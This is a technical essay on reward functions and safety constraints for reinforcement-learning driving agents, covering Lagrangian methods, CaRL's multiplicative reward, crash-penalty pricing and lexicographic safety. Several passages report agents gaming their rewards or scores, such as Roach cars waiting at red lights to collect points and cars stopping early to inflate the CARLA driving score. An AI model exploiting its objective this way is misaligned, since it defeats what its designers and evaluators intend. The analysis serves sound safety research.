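The *CRAX* results also suggest that the Lagrangian method is less fragile than OmniSafe's warning implies. Costs stayed close to the limit under most settings of PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS. The reward depended much more on ordinary training settings, and changing one of them roughly tripled the reward of three of the methods on a box-pushing task. Some of the poor rewards in published comparisons may therefore come from poor tuning rather than the safety limit.

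However, stricter limits do reduce the reward. When Tomilin and colleagues tightened PPOLag's limit from 25 to 15, it lost considerably more reward than it gained when they relaxed the limit to 35. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) set the limit to zero, and the Lagrangian methods couldn't earn a reasonable reward. The paper attributes this to unstable training. One possible reason is that the update rule lowers the multiplier only when cost is below the limit. Cost can't fall below zero, so the multiplier can rise but never fall, and every accident during training makes the agent permanently more cautious. In *ROSARL*'s experiments, constrained methods also did badly with a limit of zero, although those agents took too many risks.

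### Failures during training

A policy that meets the limit at the end of training may have broken it many times earlier. The Lagrangian method raises the multiplier only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so the agent has to break the limit before the method can correct it. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) concludes that the method may be unsuitable where safety is crucial during training, because the multiplier at any given moment may produce an unsafe policy.

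Tomilin and colleagues measured the costs of four methods during training on the easiest tasks. In one task, a humanoid robot had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods met the cost limit at the end, but three had exceeded it during training. P3O won the most tasks overall but exceeded the limit the most on this one, with an average cost more than twice the limit. PPOPID exceeded the limit less than PPOLag on every task where either did so, as Stooke and colleagues intended. *CSPO* (2026) reports how often a method is over the limit after the first 30% of training and how long it takes to recover, and its own algorithm does well on both measures. These results are more useful to someone training a real robot than the final cost alone.

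These failures do no harm in a simulator, but on a road the agent needs protection that doesn't depend on having crashed before, such as the filter Oh and colleagues use to replace dangerous actions. They report that even an approximate filter can greatly reduce violations during training, and that the agent performs as well as one trained with a constrained method.

### What an average can hide

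The usual limit applies to the average cost, so a policy can meet it and still have some very bad episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) tests a simulated car that has to reach goals. One Lagrangian method had an average cost of 16.65, but its worst tenth of episodes had costs of at least 51 and its worst hundredth at least 64. The paper's own method gives the agent a cost budget for each episode and lets it observe how much is left. Its average cost was 0.22, at least 99% of its episodes had zero cost, and it earned only slightly less reward. The method did much worse in *CRAX*, where a version called PPOSauté was safe on only a quarter of the tasks, so its success may depend on the task.

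An average can also hide where the danger is. If a car never crashes on 99% of its trips but crashes on one in 100 of the rest, its overall crash rate is one in 10,000, and those riskier trips might all pass the same school. The designer can set a separate limit for such places, limit the average harm over the worst few per cent of trips, or limit the risk in every state.

Discounting can also weaken the limit, because many algorithms constrain the discounted cost. With γ = 0.99, a crash 458 steps into a trip counts for only 1% of its full weight. If all crashes happened at that step, a discounted limit of one in 10,000 would permit a real crash rate of one in 100.

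A limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode is also very different from a limit on catastrophes. A robot passes even if it brushes against hazards 20 times in every episode. The benchmarks show that algorithms can control frequent, minor failures, but this is weaker evidence that they can control rare, serious ones.

### Proving that crashes are rare

Stating a limit of one crash in 10,000 trips is easy, but checking it takes a great deal of testing. If the true crash rate is q, the probability of n trips without a crash is (1 − q)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below q, the designer needs enough crash-free trips to make that probability 5% or less:

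$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

For q = 0.0001 this gives about 30,000 trips. A test planned to allow one crash needs about 47,400, and one planned to allow two needs about 63,000. Tomilin and colleagues evaluated each final policy over 128 episodes, which is reasonable for costs around 25. But 128 trips without a crash would show only that the crash rate is below about 2.3%.

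The same shortage of data affects the multiplier. On the simpler robots, Ray and colleagues used 30 episodes per update and 10,000 episodes per training run. A car with a crash rate of exactly one in 10,000 would crash about once in such a run. On 99.7% of the updates, the algorithm would measure no crashes and lower the penalty slightly. On an update with a crash, it would measure a rate of one in 30, more than 300 times the limit, and raise the penalty sharply.

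The 30,000 trips also have to come from one unchanged policy, under conditions like those it will meet in use. If the team retrains the car after a crash, it has to start the count again. If it tests many versions and keeps the first to pass, its confidence is lower than 95%, because a car exactly at the limit passes the test one time in 20.

Designers can get more information from each trip by limiting something more frequent than crashes. Li and Okhrin limit estimated risk, so their algorithm can learn from dangerous moments that end without a crash. But a limit on estimated risk controls the real crash rate only if the estimates are accurate, and checking their accuracy for rare crashes again takes tens of thousands of trips.

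## Ending the episode and multiplying progress by safety factors

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward function for driving that gives at most 100 points for a whole route, ends the trip at any serious violation, and gives fewer points for progress while the car is breaking a minor rule. It uses neither a limit on crashes nor a heavy crash penalty, since a collision deducts only 1 point. The function fails the parked-car test by a wide margin, but its best policy is still to complete the route without crashing wherever that is possible.

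### The formula

At each step t, the reward is

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step. Each factor $p_t$ is 1 if the car obeys a particular rule and less than 1 if it doesn't. $T$ is a penalty of 1 if the episode ends because the car has a collision or runs a red light. The episode also ends, but with $T = 0$, if the car leaves the road, runs a stop sign, strays more than 30 metres from its route or stands still for more than 90 seconds.

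| Minor violation | Factor on progress |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in oncoming lanes | 0 |
| Straying from the middle of the lane | falls from 1 to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | falls from 1 to 0 at 8 km/h over the limit |
| Coming within about a second of a collision | 0.5 |
| Harsh braking, accelerating or turning | 0.5 to 0.92 |

On a one-kilometre route, every 10 metres earns 1 point. A car that drives 10 metres at 4 km/h over the limit earns half a point instead. The last two factors stay in force for 500 steps, or 50 seconds. At the trained car's average speed of 16.4 km/h, a near miss therefore reduces the reward for the next 228 metres, a loss of about 11 points. A collision at the same place loses more, because the car earns nothing for the rest of the route.

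Factors are also easier to interpret than penalties, because a factor of 0.5 halves the reward for progress whatever the size of the other terms.

Jaeger and colleagues give three principles for designing the reward. The total reward must be finite, so that the car can't collect points forever. The reward should specify what to achieve and not how to drive. The behaviour that earns the most reward should also earn the best score on the benchmark researchers use to judge the finished car.

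T is small so that an untrained policy doesn't learn to stay still. For the same reason, when the policy breaks rules it can't yet follow, such as those on comfort, its progress must be multiplied by factors above zero. Otherwise it would earn nothing for moving.

### Comparison with an additive reward

The main comparison is with Roach, the driving system in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger et al., 2021). Its reward is a sum of several terms. The car earns up to 1 point per step for matching a desired speed, and loses points for straying from the middle of its lane, pointing the wrong way or changing its steering. A collision at v metres per second deducts 1 + v points and ends the episode. At the top desired speed of 6 metres per second, the deduction is 7 points. At ten steps per second, a car on an open road earns that much in 0.7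 seconds.

A hand-written rule sets the desired speed, lowering it to zero as the car approaches an obstacle. Knox and colleagues described a similar reward by Toromanoff and colleagues as "somewhat supervisory", because it teaches the car what speed to drive. The car also learns the rule's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues reported that Roach slowed down for vehicles in neighbouring lanes, which the rule wrongly treated as obstacles. Roach also tended to collide after right turns, where the rule missed vehicles and pedestrians on the right.

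Jaeger and colleagues found another loophole. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns the full point at every step, or about 600 points a minute. Some cars learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red. Many later stopped doing this, but even a fully trained car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, presumably because this made it more likely to catch the next red. The CaRL reward removes this incentive because waiting earns nothing.

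The researchers trained cars with both rewards in the CARLA simulator, using PPO and about 10 million steps of experience. They tested the cars on 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 deliberately dangerous situations. The benchmark's driving score runs from 0 to 100 and multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every violation.

| Reward | Driving score, batch of 256 | Driving score, batch of 1,024 |
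|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With small batches, the additive reward worked better, probably because it gives more guidance at each step. With large batches, its cars got stuck standing still on many routes. Standing still in the middle of the lane avoids the deductions for position and direction. By the end of training, the cars had begun to accelerate but not to steer. This is another case of the parking trap, although a heavy crash penalty has little to do with it here.

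The comparison changes the whole reward function at once, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from multiplying. The cap on progress or the absence of a desired speed may matter just as much.

Large batches let many simulators collect experience in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues increased the experience from 10 million to 300 million steps and the batch size from 1,024 to 16,384, and the driving score rose from 31 to 64. The starting score is below 38 because they had also given the car a wider but coarser view, which is harder to learn from. The next table compares the final car with other systems on the same routes.

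| System | How it learned | Driving score | Route completed | Pedestrian collisions per km | Vehicle collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | hand-written rules | 73 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| PlanT | imitation | 62 | 96% | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Roach | reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% | 0.45 | 2.42 |
| Think2Drive | reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% | 0.97 | 2.55 |

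CaRL collided far less often than the other two systems that used reinforcement learning, but it also trained on about 30 times as much experience as Roach. The Roach row uses that system's original training settings, and better settings had already raised its score to 34. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports that an improved imitation system has since overtaken CaRL, with a driving score of 74.7 on the same routes, though it had 0.03 pedestrian collisions per kilometre against CaRL's 0.01.

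CaRL still hit something about once every 2.7 kilometres, which is much too often for a real road. The figure isn't comparable with human crash rates, though, because the routes contain many dangerous situations close together, and the benchmark counts collisions against the car even when another vehicle runs a red light and rams it from behind.

On nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded real traffic, CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 when other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to the car. Its collision scores of 97.4 and 97.1 suggest it caused a collision in roughly 3% of drives, each only 15 seconds long.

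A variant added the terms for speeding, near misses and comfort to progress instead of multiplying progress by them. It scored higher on nuPlan, at 93.9 and 93.1, with almost the same collision scores, but it had twice as much training and its reward copied the weights in nuPlan's score. In early tests in CARLA, the additive reward made cars stand still. On nuPlan, a car begins each drive at the speed of the recorded human driver, so it can't avoid driving. Multiplying therefore seems to help most where a car can easily stay parked.

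### Why the parked-car test gives the wrong warning

A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, and a parked car earns 0. The function looks just as bad by the crash-rate test, because even a car that crashes on every trip outscores a parked one.

But neither car follows the best policy. Suppose a policy crashes with probability q, after completing a share x of the route. Without discounting, it earns at most

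$$100(1-q) + q(100x - 1) = 100 - q\,\bigl[100(1-x) + 1\bigr]$$

A policy that completes the route without any violation earns 100. If such a policy exists, every policy that sometimes crashes earns less, however rare its crashes, so no optimal policy ever crashes.

As the earlier comparison between fast and slow driving showed, the penalty has to be heavy only when faster driving earns more. Under CaRL, the route is worth 100 points at any legal speed, and speeding reduces the total, so any penalty, however small, favours the safer policy.

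The parked-car test remains a useful warning, however, because this argument depends on a flawless trip being possible.

### When some risk is unavoidable

Suppose the only way to the destination leads through a dangerous intersection halfway along the route. A car that stops before it keeps its 50 points, and the episode ends without a penalty after 90 seconds. A car that drives on crashes there with probability q and otherwise completes the route. Driving on is better if

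$$100(1-q) + 49q > 50$$

which holds for any q below 98%. The optimal policy would enter an intersection where it crashes 97 times in 100. To make the car stop when the risk is 1%, the penalty would have to exceed 4,950 points instead of 1, which would probably keep a beginner parked.

The third design principle also fails here, because the reward matches the benchmark only when a trip has no violations. If a car has completed 90% of its route without a violation and faces a single danger before the end, it should continue under CaRL's reward unless the chance of a collision exceeds 91%. Under the benchmark's driving score, which multiplies the whole result by 0.6 after a collision with a vehicle, it should stop if that chance exceeds 25%.

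### When time is short

Time limits can make haste valuable even when the reward function has no term for speed. For example, a route might have a busy intersection halfway along. A cautious driver waits for a wide gap in the traffic and never crashes, but on 10% of trips waits so long that the episode ends. It averages 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95 points. A bold driver takes narrow gaps and crashes on 5% of trips, for an average of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 49 = 97.45. The bold driver scores higher because a crash scores only one point less than getting stuck, and it crashes half as often as the cautious driver gets stuck.

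Discounting also creates an incentive to hurry. Jaeger and colleagues left out any reward for arriving sooner because the algorithm's discount factor already encourages it. They used γ = 0.99 at ten steps per second. If a car earns ρ points per step and crashes with probability h at each step, the discounted value of driving on along a long route is about

$$V = \frac{\rho - h}{1 - 0.99\,(1-h)}$$

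On a one-kilometre route at 16.4 km/h, ρ is about 0.046, so a car that never crashes has a value of about 4.6 points. A car that drives 10% faster has the same value if h is about 0.0008, or about one crash every 600 metres. The faster car scores higher under the discounted objective unless it crashes more often than that, whereas the slower car would score higher at any crash rate under the undiscounted reward function. Trained cars may not exploit this fully, but discounting greatly weakens the protection.

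The clearest evidence comes from the 15-second drives on nuPlan, which continue even after the car has completed its route. Once it has collected all 100 points, the reward function gives it no more reason to avoid a crash, apart from the 1-point penalty for a collision. Jaeger and colleagues observed that cars drove aggressively for quick progress and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions. They corrected this with a survival bonus:

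$$r_t^{*} = (1-s)\,r_t + \frac{100\,s}{N}$$

With s = 0.6 and N = 150 steps, surviving the full 15 seconds earns 60 points and completing the route earns 40. A car that crashes halfway now gets 0.4 × 49 + 30 = 49.6 points, and a car that stands still throughout gets 60. With the bonus, the reward function therefore passes the parked-car test, but the break-even crash rate is still about 79%.

### Stopping early to protect a score

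CaRL's factors apply only to the progress made while they are in force, so a later violation can't reduce points the car has already earned. The CARLA driving score instead multiplies the whole result, including earlier progress, and the drive continues after a collision.

The old version of the score, set out in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the rules of a public driving competition, multiplied by 0.5 for each pedestrian hit, 0.6 for each vehicle and 0.7 for each red light. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that this can reward a car for giving up. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the share completed, and I the average factor by which violations reduce the score per kilometre. The expected score is then about

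$$DS(x) = 100\,x\,I^{\,xL}$$

The progress factor grows steadily with distance, while the safety factor shrinks exponentially. The score peaks after −1/ln I kilometres, if the route is that long. The researchers' own car had an I of about 0.43, so its score peaked at 1.18 kilometres on routes of more than ten kilometres.

The researchers programmed the car to stop after 1.5 kilometres to allow for errors in the estimate. This raised its score from 0.96 to 5.10, although the car drove no better and completed only 11% of the distance, down from 69% without stopping.

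The car had learned by imitation, so it was the researchers who exploited the score, but an agent trained to maximise that score would have the same incentive. CARLA confirmed that participants had found that stopping partway was the best strategy. Short routes largely avoid the problem. On a 1.5-kilometre route, stopping early raises a car's score only if violations cut that score by about half per kilometre. CaRL lost much less, so its result of 64 doesn't depend on stopping early.

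Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed replacing the exponential term with I itself, which makes the score 100xI. A car's score then depends on how often it breaks the rules per kilometre, and driving further always raises it. CARLA chose another remedy in March 2025. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the factor is now

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ counts violations of type j, and the coefficient $c_j$ is 1 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for hitting a vehicle. For a car that breaks the rules at a steady rate, the score now rises with every kilometre, though more and more slowly. A car with a clean record still does better to stop if it expects a collision near the end. That may be a fault in a competition about completing routes, but a passenger would probably want the car to stop.

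Both versions also subtract less for each additional collision. On a completed route, the first pedestrian hit lowers the score from 100 to 50 under either formula, but the third lowers it by only 12.5 points under the old formula and about 8 under the new one. CaRL avoids this for collisions by ending the trip at the first one, but its minor factors have a similar weakness. A car in the oncoming lane already gets no reward for progress, so speeding as well doesn't lower its reward any further at that moment.

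If a score multiplies progress by safety factors that are all positive, it cannot rank a crash below a parked car. Under CARLA's current formula, a car that hits ten pedestrians and completes its route scores 9, while a parked car scores 0. nuPlan sets the score to zero after a collision the car caused, but this only makes the crash score the same as parking. To rank the crash lower, the designer has to subtract a penalty and decide how large it should be.

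## Deciding how much a catastrophe should count

If a crash deducts a fixed number of points, a large enough gain can make up for it. Before choosing the number, a designer has to decide whether any gain should be able to do that. If so, the catastrophe has a finite weight, and the designer needs a way to estimate that weight. If not, no fixed penalty is large enough, and safety has to rank strictly above progress.

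### The continuity axiom

The case for a finite weight comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. As Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, explain, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that four axioms are enough to give every outcome a single number, so that the better of two gambles is always the one with the higher average. Under the first three, a person can compare any two gambles, the preferences don't run in circles, and mixing both gambles with the same third one doesn't change which is better. The fourth is the continuity axiom:

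$$p \succsim q \succsim r \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha p + (1-\alpha)\,r \approx q \;\text{ for some } \alpha \in [0,1]$$

Here ≿ means "at least as good as" and ≈ means "equally good". If q lies between p and r, some gamble on p and r is exactly as good as q.

Knox and colleagues base the break-even crash rate on this axiom, with a full trip as p, a parked car as q and a crash as r. Because a full trip is better than parking, the rate must be above zero, and any crash risk below it is worth taking for the trip.

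We can also use the axiom to convert an acceptable risk into a penalty. In the running example, suppose a crashed trip earns nothing for progress. If the highest crash risk someone would accept is one in 10,000 trips, the implied penalty is K = 999,900.

People who drive despite the risk behave roughly as the continuity axiom requires, but the theory doesn't prove that they must. Someone who refuses every risk of killing a child, whatever the gain, violates that axiom and can still satisfy the other three.

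### Ranking safety above progress

Shakerinava and colleagues work out what follows if continuity fails for one catastrophic outcome. Under their "Safety First" axiom, a gamble with any chance of the catastrophe is worse than every gamble with no chance of it.

A theorem Hausner published in 1954 covers preferences of this kind. Each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of one, and the lists are ordered lexicographically, so a later number matters only if all the earlier ones are equal. With one catastrophic outcome, two numbers per outcome are enough. A safe outcome scores (0, u), where u measures progress, and the catastrophe scores (−1, 0). The average of the first number is then minus the probability of catastrophe.

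A policy that crashes once in 10,000 trips and completes the rest therefore ranks below one that crashes once in 10,001 but only ever creeps forward a metre. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty or an acceptable crash rate. Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, in finite problems with discounting, some policy that never chooses at random is optimal from every starting state. When the designer sets a limit on failures instead, the best policy may have to choose at random, and it may differ between starting states.

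The bound in *ROSARL* implies that a large enough finite penalty can also make only the safest policies optimal in a single known environment. But unlike a strict ranking, the penalty has to be chosen to suit the environment.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents training algorithms based on this idea. In one family of them, the agent learns a separate value estimate for each objective. It keeps every action whose estimated safety is within a small tolerance τ of the best, then chooses the one with the highest estimated progress.

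The tolerance allows some safety to be traded for progress again. To guarantee a strict ranking, τ must be smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions, which designers generally can't know in advance. With a larger tolerance, safety can fall short of the best possible level by up to τ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a tolerance of one in a million per decision could add up to one in 10,000.

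The experiments gave mixed results. In a large grid world with unsafe squares, a random move replaced the agent's chosen move a tenth of the time. The safest agent was a lexicographic agent that earned no reward. Two other lexicographic agents were somewhat less safe but earned the most reward of the methods compared.

In a simulated intersection with dense traffic, every algorithm collided about as often as an agent acting at random, though all of them learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms "fail gracefully" here, because an agent that can't improve its safety still improves its progress. This would be a bad way for a real car to fail, because an agent that can't tell safe actions from dangerous ones should probably stop.

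### Hard cases for both views

An ordinary car journey is a hard case for strict ranking. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, gives the official American death rate for the first half of 2026 as 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, there is about one death per 9.8 million ten-mile trips. If staying at home carries no risk, a strict ranking rules out the trip, whether it is to buy a newspaper or to attend a job interview.

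Staying at home has risks too. A patient who needs a hospital may die without the trip, and if that death counts as a catastrophe, the ranking can favour driving. But the ranking always favours the option with the lower risk of catastrophe, even if the difference is one in a billion. The value of the trip matters only when the risks are exactly equal, which almost never happens when the probabilities come from real traffic.

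The simple two-number version also treats all catastrophes as equally bad, so a crash that kills one person scores the same as one that kills 30. A designer could instead put the expected number of deaths first, but the deaths would then have finite weights relative to one another.

If a catastrophe has a finite weight, a large enough gain can outweigh it. When a death counts as a loss of $14 million, the reward function favours making a $20 million delivery even if it is certain to kill someone, which hardly anyone would accept. A designer can prevent this within a single trip by capping the progress reward. With at most 100 points for a trip and a crash penalty of K = 999,900, a certain crash is never worth it. Gains still add up over many trips, so 1.4 million trips worth $10 each offset one death, but people already accept this kind of trade by having roads.

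Finite weights describe how people drive much better than strict ranking does. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that strict ranking suits only goals that can't be traded off, and that such goals may be less common in practice. It makes most sense where the agent can avoid the catastrophe completely and still do its job. They suggest using it to keep an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment for running software. A designer who finds both views partly right can use a safety constraint to exclude high-risk policies and a finite weight to choose among the rest.

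### Pricing risk in money

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing metres, minutes and collisions in money to put them on one scale. The reward then becomes the expected change in net profit, summed over everyone the drive affects. They knew of no driving research that had trained an agent this way. Death is the hardest term to price, but governments already assign it a monetary value.

The value of a statistical life is the amount a group of people would pay in total for small safety improvements that prevent one expected death among them. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives the example of someone who would pay $1,000 to lower their yearly risk of death by one in 10,000. Ten thousand such people would prevent one expected death, so the value is $10 million. This figure is a price for small reductions in risk, not for a life as such. It doesn't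 hold for much larger risks, because people can't pay a large multiple of their income.

The value of a statistical life was $11.6 million in 2020, so a trip worth $10 broke even at a fatality risk of 1 in 1.16 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a web page that the department keeps up to date, now gives a value of $14.2 million, so the same trip breaks even at 1 in 1.42 million.

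These prices show how light the usual crash penalties are. In the running example, a full trip earns 100 points. If the trip is worth $10, each point is worth 10 cents, so a penalty of K = 200 values a crash at $20. At that rate, the penalty for a death should be 142 million points.

Even the correct price doesn't ensure that a car is as safe as a human driver. If the $10 trip is five miles long, the break-even risk is about 14 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 14 times the current American average. At that risk, having the car is worth no more than not having it. With an average human driver, the risk on the same route costs about 72 cents, which leaves the trip worth $9.28. The designer should therefore compare the car with the best alternative people have, which is often a human driver.

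The price itself is uncertain. The department bases it on studies of how much more employers pay for riskier jobs. It found 15 studies that used a complete national record of deaths at work, and averaged the nine it considered usable to get $9.1 million in 2012. The estimates it excluded included one of $36 million, which it called implausibly high. These studies also assume that workers know how dangerous their jobs are.

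### Injuries, deaths and who suffers them

Most crashes kill no one, so if every collision carries the same penalty, it will be too light for the worst crashes or too heavy for the others. *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the US truck and bus regulator FMCSA, values each grade of injury as a fraction of a statistical life. The table applies those fractions to the current value of a statistical life, $14.2 million.

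| Injury | Fraction of a statistical life | Value | Break-even risk for a $10 trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | 1 in 4,260 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 | 1 in 66,740 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million | 1 in 149,100 |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million | 1 in 377,720 |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million | 1 in 842,060 |
| Fatal | 1 | $14.2 million | 1 in 1.42 million |

These values leave out medical bills, lost work and damaged property. With those included, FMCSA puts the average cost of a large-truck crash, in 2023 dollars, at $49,398 if no one is hurt, $326,810 if someone is injured and $15.2 million if someone dies. A fatal crash costs about 300 times as much as one without injuries. The running limit of one crash in 10,000 trips, at $10 a trip, implies a cost of about $100,000 per crash. That is reasonable for a mixture of scrapes and light injuries but far too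 low for a death.

A simulator usually records a collision and its speed but not any resulting injuries, so the designer also needs a model of how likely each type of injury is at that speed.

The victims are often people who gain nothing from the trip. Pedestrians and cyclists made up 21% of American road deaths in 2025, according to TRIP's report on national crash data, *Addressing Americas Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026). Suppose a swerve lowers the passenger's risk of death by one in ten million and raises a cyclist's by two in ten million. The swerve scores better than staying on course if the reward function counts only the passenger's risk, but worse if it weights both people's risks equally.

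Wage studies are a weak guide here because workers accept extra risk in return for pay, while a cyclist has agreed to no such trade. This is arguably a reason to give harm to outsiders more weight. The money approach can include such a weight but provides no way to set it.

The US Department of Transportation assigns every life the same value, whatever the person's age or income, partly as a matter of policy. If the value varied with income, a car using it might take more risks in poor neighbourhoods, where people can pay less for safety. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, by contrast, adopted guidance in 2024 that counted a child's life at twice an adult's, but withdrew it in February 2026, according to the summary *CPSC returns to single VSL for all ages*.

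### Asking people and learning from their choices

A designer can also ask people directly how small the risk of a crash would have to be before they took a particular trip instead of staying at home. This question is based on the continuity axiom, and the designer can use the break-even formula to calculate K from the answer. Such questions can also cover risks that no job market puts a price on.

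People find very small probabilities hard to judge. The Department of Transportation notes that in surveys of this kind, the amount people say they would pay often fails to rise in proportion to the risk. If someone offers $500 to avoid a risk of one in 10,000 and also $500 to avoid a risk of five in 10,000, the first answer implies a value of $5 million and the second implies $1 million. Hypothetical answers may also differ from what people would really do.

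Asking people to compare finished drives is easier, and several methods learn a reward function from such comparisons. But if everyone prefers the parked car to every crash, however much progress came first, the answers show only that K exceeds the progress in those drives, not whether it should be a thousand points or a billion. Determining how large K should be requires questions that involve risks.

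Another approach infers the weights from what designers have already chosen. Knox and colleagues mention inverse reward design, a 2017 method that learns from reward functions designers tuned by trial and error on several versions of a task. It treats a designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted rather than as the final definition of the task. This is a sensible response to careless weights, but the evidence may contain very little about catastrophes. If seven of nine driving teams rank crashing above staying parked, a method that treats their penalties as correct will learn the same mistake.

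Knox and colleagues point out a more general problem, which is that there is no obvious way to tell whether a learned reward function is right without already knowing the true one. They recommend running the parked-car and crash-rate tests on learned reward functions too. Many of the older methods also learn only the weights, so the designer still has to list the terms.

### When the average is the wrong summary

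Even with the right penalty for each harm, adding up expected harm may miss something people care about. Suppose two fleets of cars each average one crash a day. In the first, crashes are independent. In the second, a software fault causes 1,000 crashes on one day in 1,000, and there are none on other days. A weighted sum gives both fleets the same score, but the second would be worse for a city with too few ambulances to handle 1,000 crashes in one day.

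Conditional value at risk is the average result over the worst share of cases, such as the worst 1% of days. Value at risk is the threshold where that worst share begins.

| Fleet | Average crashes per day | Average over the worst 1% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Independent crashes | 1 | 4.4 |
| Rare software fault | 1 | 100 |

The faulty fleet's worst 1% of days include every day with 1,000 crashes. Those days make up a tenth of the group and the others have no crashes, so the average is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. The other fleet has four crashes or a few more on each of its worst days.

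The measure helps much less when a designer applies it to single trips with one kind of crash. If a crash costs C and happens with probability q, and nothing else varies, the average cost over the worst share α of trips is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \begin{cases} qC/\alpha & \text{if } q \le \alpha \\ C & \text{if } q > \alpha \end{cases}$$

With α = 1%, a car that crashes once in 10,000 trips scores C/100 instead of the ordinary average of C/10,000, as if the penalty were 100 times heavier. Once the crash rate passes 1%, the score stops rising, so a car that crashes on 2% of trips scores the same as one that crashes on half of them. The measure is more useful for harms that vary in size, or for a whole fleet, where it can detect crashes that happen together. The designer must still choose α, and people have even less experience choosing α than choosing a penalty.

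### Choosing the weight after training

A designer who can't settle on a weight can put off the decision until after training. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, each car had a random collision weight between 0 and 1, which the policy received as an input along with the car's speed and surroundings. One network learned a range of driving styles, and its users can choose one by setting the weight.

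The setting influences crashes. Near the end of training, 49% of collisions involved at least one car with a weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of pairs would include such a car by chance. Pairs in which both cars had a weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. Crashes also depend on the other driver, because driving carefully can't prevent every collision with a careless car.

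The researchers set the weights to the maximum for their tests, and collision rates were still too high for real roads. One reason may be that the maximum is low. At 10 metres per second, the full penalty cancels the reward from only about 400 metres of driving (eight waypoints, about five seconds apart), although a collision also ends the drive and loses any later rewards. Raising the weights above 1 probably wouldn't help, since the network has never trained with such values. The designer therefore has to include a heavy enough penalty in the training range, which brings back the difficulties of training with heavy penalties.

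Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, used ten adjustable weights to get aggressive, normal and cautious drivers from one trained policy. They then used these drivers as surrounding traffic to test other driving systems. In the harder set of scenes, all five systems scored lowest when the surrounding cars were cautious, perhaps because cautious cars are more often in the way. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, also gave each car random weights in training, to expose their policy to more varied traffic. Both teams varied the weights to produce different driving behaviour, so neither team had to decide which weight a real car should use.

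Knox and colleagues see a good use for setting weights after training where prices change. For example, a car could give fuel more weight when petrol prices rise, without retraining. Collision weights are different because the person who sets them may not be the one at risk. If passengers could choose, someone late for a flight might select the aggressive setting, and pedestrians would bear part of the risk without having any say. The manufacturer or a regulator would have to use one of the methods above to set a minimum collision weight.

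### Letting a program search for the reward

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used AI models to do most of the work of designing reward functions for agents that race in a video game. Given a short written description of the goal, a language model writes a batch of reward functions, each a weighted sum, and chooses the weights itself. The system discards the less promising functions and trains an agent on each of the others. A second model compares videos of the agents in pairs and picks the best agent. A person then comments on the winner, and the language model uses the comments to write the next batch.

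The system produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, a racing agent that beat top human players after experts spent a long time refining its reward function. Unlike some earlier systems, the new system doesn't need a numerical measure of success. This helps with goals such as good sportsmanship, which people recognise easily but struggle to put into a formula.

The lack of that measure is a serious problem when catastrophes are rare. The second model is given one recorded drive per agent, so a crash that happens once in 10,000 trips would almost never appear in the recordings. Two agents whose crash rates differ tenfold could look identical on video.

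The step that discards reward functions can also overlook mistakes about crashes. It scores each function by how often the function agrees with earlier comparisons between drives, from −1 for never to 1 for always. If only one comparison in 100 involves a crash, a reward function that gets that one wrong and the others right still scores 0.98. Newer AI models would probably write better reward functions and judge the videos more accurately, but someone would still need to tell them how much risk to accept and show them enough crashes to measure it.

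## Language models trained to finish tasks and answer questions

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has a choice like the car's when someone asks it a question. It can answer and risk being wrong, or say "I don't know", which is like staying parked. If a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", guessing is the better choice, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

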